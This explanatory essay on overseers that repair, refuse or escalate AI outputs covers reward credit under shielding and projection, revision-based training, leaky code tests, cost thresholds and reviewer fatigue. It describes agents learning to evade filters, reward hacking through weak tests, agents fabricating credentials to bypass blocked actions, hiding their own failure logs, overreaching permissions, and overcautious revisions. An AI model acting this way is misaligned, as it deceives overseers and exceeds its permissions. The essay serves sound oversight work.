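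The note also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Tucker and Edmondson describe a nurse who found that a colleague from intensive care had left one of that unit's special beds on her ward. She returned the bed and told the intensive care manager what had happened, so the manager could tell the other nurses there. At the shop, the note should go to whoever maintains the link between the generator and the payment records. A customer service manager could apologise to the woman with the kettle, but couldn't stop the generator from reading the wrong record again.

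## How repair changes what a model learns in training

A company may also use a generator's outputs to train it further. Suppose the shop asks customers to rate each email from 1 to 5 and trains the generator on the ratings. The generator drafts a reply that contains another customer's card number, the overseer rewrites it well, and the customer rates the rewritten email a 5. If the shop's software attaches that 5 to the original draft, training makes the generator more likely to write similar drafts.

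In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. When an overseer edits an action, the agent may receive a reward that the overseer's edit earned.

### Two actions that earn the same reward

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action, which earns 1, or an unsafe one, which would earn −10. The overseer replaces every unsafe action with the safe one, and the agent receives the reward. If p is the probability that the agent chooses the unsafe action, its average reward is:

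> (1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1

The average reward is the same for every p, so nothing in training pushes p down. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 will stay there, apart from random drift. This does no harm while the overseer catches everything. If the company removes the overseer, the average reward falls to −4.5. If the overseer stays but misses one unsafe action in 100, the agent does harm in 50 of every 10,000 steps. An agent that had learned to choose the unsafe action only 1% of the time would do harm in one of every 10,000.

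The agent may even learn to prefer the unsafe action. If its own safe replies earn 0.7 and the overseer's rewrites earn 1, it does better by writing drafts that need rewriting. The same can happen if the reward doesn't account for harm. Suppose safe and repaired actions earn 1, but an unsafe action that gets past the overseer earns 2 because it finishes the job faster. If the overseer misses one unsafe action in 100, unsafe actions earn 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 on average, slightly more than safe ones.

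The obvious remedy is to deduct some reward for each correction, but the deduction applies only when the overseer catches the agent. With a deduction of 0.2, the unsafe action in the first example earns 0.8, and p falls. The shop's generator could avoid the deduction by leaving out card numbers, or by spelling them out in words if the filter recognises only digits. It could also learn to avoid harmless phrases that the overseer flags by mistake, such as "your card ending 1881".

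What a model learns from repair also depends on the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore changes to the agent's actions, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce the reward. They conclude that developers can choose an algorithm that keeps an agent from learning to get around its constraints.

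### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed an overseer called a shield, which works much like an edit automaton. They compute it before training from safety rules and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield stops the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

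A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and overwrite an unsafe choice. With overwriting, the agent learns from the safe action that the shield carried out, but the designer must also decide how to reward the unsafe action that the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues say the designer can punish the unsafe action, or give it the same reward as the replacement, as in the two-action example. They accept that the second option may make unsafe actions part of the agent's best strategy, but don't consider this a problem as long as the shield stays on. The shield also has to stay on if the designer uses punishment, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing unsafe actions.

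In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. Punishment hurt performance in one grid world, though, where the only agent to find the best path received no penalties and gave the shield a ranking of three actions to choose from.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined what happens when the shield is removed. Its agents played a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake must eat apples without colliding with itself or its rival. The shield blocked risky turns before the agent chose. In some versions it also deducted 100 points from the agent's reward for every blocked turn. After training one type of agent, which had incentives to take risks, the researchers ran 1,000 games under each condition:

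| How the agent trained | Wins with the shield on | Wins with the shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield without penalties | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, chance could explain the differences between the agents' results, so anyone who tested them only this way would have thought them equally good. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent that had trained with a shield and no penalties. Adding penalties to shielded training closed less than half of this gap. The paper suggests that the penalties came too early to teach the agent clearly, because they punished turns that might lead to a collision later rather than the move that caused one.

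The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions by colliding. Learning from mistakes this way is fine in Snake but not when an agent is paying real invoices, though a company could let its agent make those mistakes in a simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as an advantage that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task without learning by trial and error what to avoid. This is an advantage if the shield is always present and never fails.

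### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to keep an agent's actions safe. Suppose a motor can safely run at any speed from 0 to 10, and the agent asks for 14:

- Replacement substitutes some other safe speed, such as 3, chosen at random or by a backup controller.
- Projection substitutes the nearest safe speed, which is 10.
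- Masking prevents the agent from asking for more than 10 in the first place.

With replacement and projection, the designer must choose what the agent learns from. If projection changes 14 to 10, and running at 10 earns a reward of 1, there are four options:

| Option | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Naive | 14 earned 1 |
| Penalty | 14 earned 1 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 10 earned 1 |
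| Both | 14 earned 1 minus a penalty, and 10 earned 1 |

Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that could move only in two dimensions. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less often than projection. With both methods, the penalty option gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

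Learning from the safe action helped when projection produced that action but did harm when replacement did. Krasowski and colleagues think this is because replacement can produce an action that the agent was very unlikely to choose, and some algorithms assume that the agent is learning from its own choices.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection can slow learning. If the highest safe value is 10, actions of 14 and 40 both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that 14 was closer to being safe. The paper calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of w, the penalty is 16w for 14 and 900w for 40, which pushes the agent towards the safe range.

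For one of the two algorithms tested, penalties clearly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and a drone, and helped slightly with managing a building's energy. They made performance slightly worse in a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles. On the pendulum, too large a penalty could seriously harm performance.

This remedy would be hard to apply to text, because the size of an edit is a poor measure of how serious the mistake is. An overseer can correct the refund from $64 to $46 by swapping just two digits.

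### Training with the overseer that will be used later

The case for training an agent under an overseer is strongest if the same overseer will always be present. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone with a safety filter that makes the smallest correction needed to keep the drone within set limits. A controller trained without the filter followed its course poorly once the filter was turned on, because the controller and filter interfered with each other. A controller trained with the filter, and penalized for corrections, flew more smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may come to depend on the filter, but they designed their method for a filter that stays on.

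*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which is also about robots, calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training. If this applies to language models, a company that replaces its overseer should test the generator with the new one, even if the new one is better.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. But the proof covers the agent and filter together, and an agent can perform well with a filter while depending on it completely.

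Agents can also become safer under a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car heavily early in training, but much less later, as the agent's own steering improved. Early on, the car strayed so far from its path that the attempt ended even with the filter, so the agent probably had an incentive to steer better, unlike the agent in the two-action example.

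These experiments used games, simulations and robots, mostly with a precise definition of a safe action, and none of them trained a language model. The credit problem follows from how rewards are calculated, so it can affect a language model too, but the experiments don't show how large the effect would be or whether penalties would correct it.

### Revisions as lessons

Some training methods for language models use repairs deliberately as lessons. The best known comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic:

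1. A model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. It criticises its own answer according to a written principle, chosen at random from a list.
3. It revises the answer in line with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated with other principles.
4. The developers pair the original prompt with the final revision and train the model to give that answer.

The last step avoids the credit problem because it uses supervised fine-tuning, which makes the target text more likely. The target is the revision, so the harmful draft gets no credit. In the two-action example, this would be like training the agent to copy the safe action, which lowers p even though both actions receive the same reward.

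The revisions in *Constitutional AI* rarely refused to engage with a sensitive subject, and usually discussed it harmlessly. In the full method, reinforcement learning follows the revision stage. Researchers still use critique and revision. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, fine-tuned a Mistral model on revised answers after instructing the reviser to use only the specific criticism it had received.

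The method depends on the revision being better than the draft. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as R(revision) > R(draft), where R measures how well an answer follows the principles. Revisions don't always meet this condition. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that harmless answers could be flagged and changed unnecessarily until the researchers reworded the prompts. A model trained on such changes might learn to be overcautious. The separate rewriter in Verma and colleagues' experiment made answers less useful, and a generator trained on its rewrites would probably become less useful too.

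Fine-tuning only on the revision also discards information about what was wrong with the draft. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) kept this information. People marked the passages they liked and disliked in a response and explained why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. This worked better than training on a choice between two separate responses, or on a complete rewrite. When two versions differ in one passage, it is clearer to the model what to change.

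Showing a model the mistake and its correction together may also help, because fine-tuning on clean revisions alone gives it no practice at noticing its own mistakes. Language models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples that contained errors followed by corrections, and this failure became 76.0% less common.

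### Wrong repairs as lessons

If the shop trained its generator on repaired emails, one of the lessons might be:

> We refunded $64 on 3 March.

This is a plausible repair of the kettle draft, but it teaches the generator to leave out the card number while still quoting the wrong customer's refund. Suppose the generator reads the wrong record for 100 emails a week, and 80 of these contain a card number. After training on such repairs, perhaps only 10 do. The overseer's flags fall from 80 to 10, which looks like an improvement, but the generator still reads the wrong record for 100 emails a week, and training has removed most of the flags that would have led someone to the fault.

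Human corrections can also be poor training data. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed about 40,000 steps in which people had taken over from a reinforcement learning agent. The people's actions were worse than those in human demonstrations of the task, and did not consistently improve the agent's situation. One reason may be that a person who steps in can't see the agent's whole strategy and may follow a different one. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that relies less on the quality of the correction. RLIF treats a person stepping in as a negative reward, so the agent learns that something was wrong without copying what the person did next. The shop could similarly record that an employee had changed a draft, without assuming that the employee's version was right.

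For code, tests usually determine which outputs a model learns from. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), programmers judged 53.6% of a model's tests to be correct but incomplete. Wrong programs passed mainly because the tests left something out. The tests also rejected good programs. Of the programs that failed them, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

A model can also learn to write poor tests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write tests as well as fix bugs. For one bug in Django, the model's test covered only one of the two places in the code it should have covered, but still passed the reward check. Such tests are unreliable for judging bug fixes.

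Training a model with leaky tests does not necessarily make it better at exploiting the gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training small code models on the original tests with training them on corrected ones. The researchers identified wrong programs that passed a standard set of tests but failed a larger one. The share of such programs stayed flat during training, even though the original tests rewarded them, and the models improved with either set of tests.

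This is reassuring, but the models from two of the families had only 1 to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than leading systems have. A stronger model might find gaps that these missed. A flat share also means that training didn't remove the wrong programs. Wrong security patches pass weak checks often enough that even a constant share could matter.

AI developers can improve the tests before they train on the results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training agents. Two families of language models looked for mistakes in patches that had passed the tests. When an input confirmed a mistake, the researchers turned that input into a new test. They discarded any test that rejected the software developers' own patch or any patch the models had not labelled wrong. This left 493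 new tests for 143 tasks.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches that the models had labelled wrong, without seeing the models' verdicts. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. Some of the new tests may therefore reject correct patches, and an agent trained on those tests would learn to avoid writing such patches.

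## Choosing between editing, refusing and escalating

Before a repaired output can reach a customer or a training set, the overseer has to choose repair over refusal. That choice depends on five quantities:

- q is the share of repairs passing the check that are correct.
- V is the value of releasing a correct repair.
- H is the harm from releasing a wrong one.
- R is the cost of a refusal, such as a customer who gets no answer.
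- S is the cost of hiding the generator's failure from reviewers.

On average, releasing a repair is worth qV − (1 − q)H − S, and refusing is worth −R. Repair is therefore better when:

> q > (H + S − R) / (V + H)

Suppose a correct reply to a customer is worth 1, a stock message is worth −0.5, and the overseer reports every repair, so S is about 0. If a wrong reply is worth −2, repairing is better than sending the stock message when more than half of the repairs are correct. If a wrong reply is worth −20, about 93% must be correct.

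| Situation (V = 1) | H | R | S | Repair if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest harm, repairs reported | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Modest harm, repairs hidden | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Serious harm, repairs reported | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Serious harm, repairs hidden | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Serious harm, but refusal is also costly | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0.24 |

If hiding a failure counts as a loss of 0.5, the threshold rises by 17 percentage points in the modest case and by only 2 in the serious one. Reporting repairs can therefore justify many low-stakes edits but does little to justify dangerous ones.

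### A rough value of q for security patches

Of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped a known crash, 67% also passed the developers' tests. If q were 0.67, with R = 0.5 and S = 0, repair would be better than refusal as long as the harm from a wrong patch was less than about 3.5 times the benefit of a correct one, but few security flaws are mild enough to meet that condition.

The 67% only approximates q, because the developers' tests cover few inputs and may pass a bad patch, and they sometimes reject a patch that removes the vulnerability. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly patched Fiber, a web framework, but also improved a test file that the developers later changed. The evaluation software couldn't merge the two versions, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one run. Le and colleagues now restore the test files first, but a benchmark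 that doesn't do this will underestimate q.

The developers' own fix may also be defective. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found official patches that failed to stop the known attack, although some of the models' patches for the same vulnerabilities worked. In one case, models repairing a vulnerability disclosed in 2023 also protected a second, similar route that the developers did not fix until June 2026.

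### Chow's reject option

The repair rule is a version of an old rule from pattern recognition. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as handwritten digits. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow worked out in 1957 when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then related the share of errors to the share of cases declined.

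Suppose a classifier gets no penalty for a correct answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and a penalty of c for declining to answer. Under Chow's rule, it answers only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. If c = 0.2, it must be more than 80% sure. The repair rule gives the same threshold when H = 1, R = c, and V and S are both 0.

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's true chance of being right is known. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* considers the rule inappropriate when that chance has only been estimated from data, and prefers to set the threshold using measured rates of right and wrong decisions. For an overseer, then, a language model's stated 95% confidence in a repair is no substitute for checking how often such repairs are correct.

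### When a person takes over

Refusing an output often means giving the task to a person, who can also make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace Chow's fixed penalty for refusing with the expected loss from the person's errors. If there is no penalty for using the person's time and all mistakes are equally bad, the program should hand over the task whenever the person is more likely than the program to be right.

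To add escalation to the repair rule, let e be the chance that the person gets the output right and L the value of the time they spend. Escalating is then worth eV − (1 − e)H − L. If e = 0.9, q = 0.67 and H = 2, escalating beats repairing as long as L is below about 0.7. If H = 20, escalating also beats repairing by a wide margin, but refusing beats both, because the person's 90% chance of being right is below the 93% threshold. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that human approval is enough.

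*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler rule that assumes the person is always right. A model should escalate if its chance of being right is below 1 − L/H, where L is the cost of a person's time and H is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75%. The paper tests eight models on past decisions such as loan approvals. Even when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some models tended to act at about 54% accuracy, while others still tended to escalate at 91%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

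The models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation. Its decisions were almost perfect when they supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% were right when they didn't, because it made up a figure. A model can learn to apply the rule, but someone still has to supply the accuracy, q.

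People can be poor judges too, especially when they have to review many actions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before acting. At one point, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product.

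In normal use, Anthropic's customers reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may read plans more carefully or disagree with more of them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of decisions. With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, but only 42% of the dangerous ones did when the reviewer was sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of real people. But if fatigue works roughly this way, each unnecessary escalation lowers e for the cases that matter.

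### Shutting down and stabilising

Bainbridge advised engineers to shut a failing process down automatically if shutdown was simple and inexpensive. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to be stabilised. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought engineers shouldn't build a process if no reliable automatic response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

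In the repair rule, this distinction mostly affects R. An email can usually wait, so R is small. But suppose an agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases, and stopping would keep thousands of customers from using their accounts. If R = 15 and H = 20, even a repair with a 30% chance of being correct is better than stopping.

The overseer can stabilise the system without completing the agent's plan. It could restore the old database and then wait for a person, much as an autopilot can hold a plane level while the crew looks for the fault. A company can also make stopping safer in advance. If the agent copies all the records before deleting any, the overseer can stop it halfway with little harm.

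### A card number

Masking a card number almost always removes the number, so q depends on whether the rest of the draft is right. The rest is probably right if the card is the customer's own, but not if it is someone else's, as in the kettle draft.

Suppose 90% of the flagged drafts quote the customer's own card, and that masking the number produces a correct reply for all of these and a wrong one for the rest. Then q = 0.9, and with H = 2, masking every draft is better than refusing every draft. But the overseer can do better still by comparing the card's last four digits with the customer's account, then masking the number if they match and stopping the draft if they don't. Although q is 0.9 on average, it is 0 for the other 10% of drafts, and this simple comparison finds most of them.

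### An injection flaw

For the program that let attackers insert their own commands into a shell command, the decision to release a doubtful patch depends on whether anyone is using the program.

If the company hasn't released it yet, refusing the patch only causes a delay. With R = 0.5 and H = 20, a patch needs a 93% chance of being correct, so 67% is far too low. The overseer should send the patch back or ask for stronger tests.

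If customers already use the program, refusing the patch leaves them exposed. Suppose leaving the flaw open does 10 units of harm, and a wrong patch does 12 because the flaw remains and people stop worrying about it. The threshold for releasing a patch is then a (12 − 10)/(1 + 12), or about 15%, chance that it is correct, so a patch with a 67% chance is well worth releasing.

In this example a false fix is worse than no fix, as Le and colleagues argue, but only by 2. A correct patch is 11 better than doing nothing, so the risk is still worth taking. The company can reduce the extra harm from a false fix by treating the flaw as open until someone has properly tested the patch. If it can switch off the affected feature with little disruption, it should do that instead, because refusal then does little harm again.

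### A step that suggests a harmful aim

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its payment records, and the agent's plan includes deleting the log of its own failed payments to hide them. The overseer could change this step to archiving the log. The new step is harmless, so q is close to 1 if the overseer judges only that step. But the original step was also evidence about the generator, and the edit doesn't fix whatever led the generator to propose it.

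Suppose one run in 1,000 has a harmful aim, and a step like this appears in half of those runs but in only one in 1,000 ordinary runs. A run that produces the step then has about a one in three chance of having a harmful aim, and editing the step does not change that chance. If the agent tries ten more harmful steps and the overseer catches each with 90% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

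Some systems edit an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a model replaces an unsafe thought with the one the agent "should have had instead". *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested a similar correction with ten combinations of models and software. Agents completed more legitimate work in all ten, and safety on covertly malicious tasks held steady or improved in eight.

That is a good result for agents that misjudge a situation or are too cautious. It doesn't show that an agent with a harmful aim of its own would give it up. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that made up credentials to get around blocked actions, and recommend checking whole sections of a plan against the agent's goal and rejecting any identifier that isn't on a list of valid ones.

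In the payment log case, the overseer should stop the run, keep the original plan and alert a person, who can then look at the agent's other runs. Two out of three such alerts would have innocent causes, so the person should investigate before drawing conclusions. The cause might be a hostile instruction on a web page, which may also affect other agents that read the page.

### Sending the output back with reasons

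An overseer can explain the problem to the generator instead of editing the output or refusing outright. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 need review and the reviewer denies 7. After four of these denials the agent finds a safer route, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

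Under OpenAI's documented rules, an agent that has been denied an action must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Codex also ends the run after repeated denials. Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user for approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. These limits make sense because repeated denials are evidence that the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that repeated replanning can still end in an unsafe plan.

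Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate when an edit could replace an explanation. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The user had specified the level of access, so an overseer could have substituted the narrower role and reported the change. In the other, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The overseer blocked this and asked the user what to do. To edit the action, it would have had to guess where the user wanted the report to go.

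Sending an action back with reasons may not stop an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer does not monitor.

### Suggesting the edit, or releasing it with a report

The overseer can also show its edit to a person as a suggestion. This is useful when the person knows something the overseer doesn't, such as whether a manager approved an invoice. But it may not save much of the person's time. In Biolo and colleagues' Trento pilot study, programmers took an average of 13.8 minutes to repair a program with AI help and 15.6 minutes by hand. The study had only eight participants, so even that small saving is uncertain.

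If the system releases the repair and reports the original to a reviewer, the customer doesn't have to wait. This reduces S but does not change q or H, so it suits frequent, low-stakes faults, such as a reply that includes the customer's own card number. It does not suit an untested change to a payment system, because the report would reach the reviewer after the money had gone.

### Choosing without knowing the numbers

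One objection to the rule is that companies seldom know q, H or S. People may not agree on which actions are risky. Turan had language models play three reviewers and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

However, precise values are often unnecessary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, suppose a company thinks q is between 0.6 and 0.75. With R = 0.5 and S = 0, it should repair if H is below 2.75 and refuse if H is above 5. It needs better estimates only when H is between those values.

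A company that can't quantify the harm of a refusal can set a limit instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) considers two kinds. One caps the average harm from accepted answers and accepts as many as possible within that cap. The other fixes the share of answers to accept and minimises the harm from them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which accepts the cases with the lowest expected harm. If the shop's staff can read 40 of its 400 flagged drafts a week, they should read the 40 in which a wrong repair is most likely or would do the most harm. This requires only a rough ranking. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate when a content moderation model is right, which could help produce one.

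S is the hardest quantity to estimate, but a company can make it small by reporting repairs to someone who will act on the reports. The company can estimate q by having people check a random sample of repairs. If H = 20, R = 0.5 and S = 0, a reviewer who checks 41 sampled repairs and finds them all correct can be about 95% confident that q is above the threshold. The reviewer should sample each kind of fault separately and start a new sample when the generator or the overseer changes.

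This approach is impractical when the possible harm is extreme. If H = 1,000, the reviewer would need about 2,000 correct repairs in a row, and very few companies will check that many for each kind of fault. An overseer should then repair an output only if it can work out the right answer from reliable information, or if stopping would be about as dangerous as a wrong repair.
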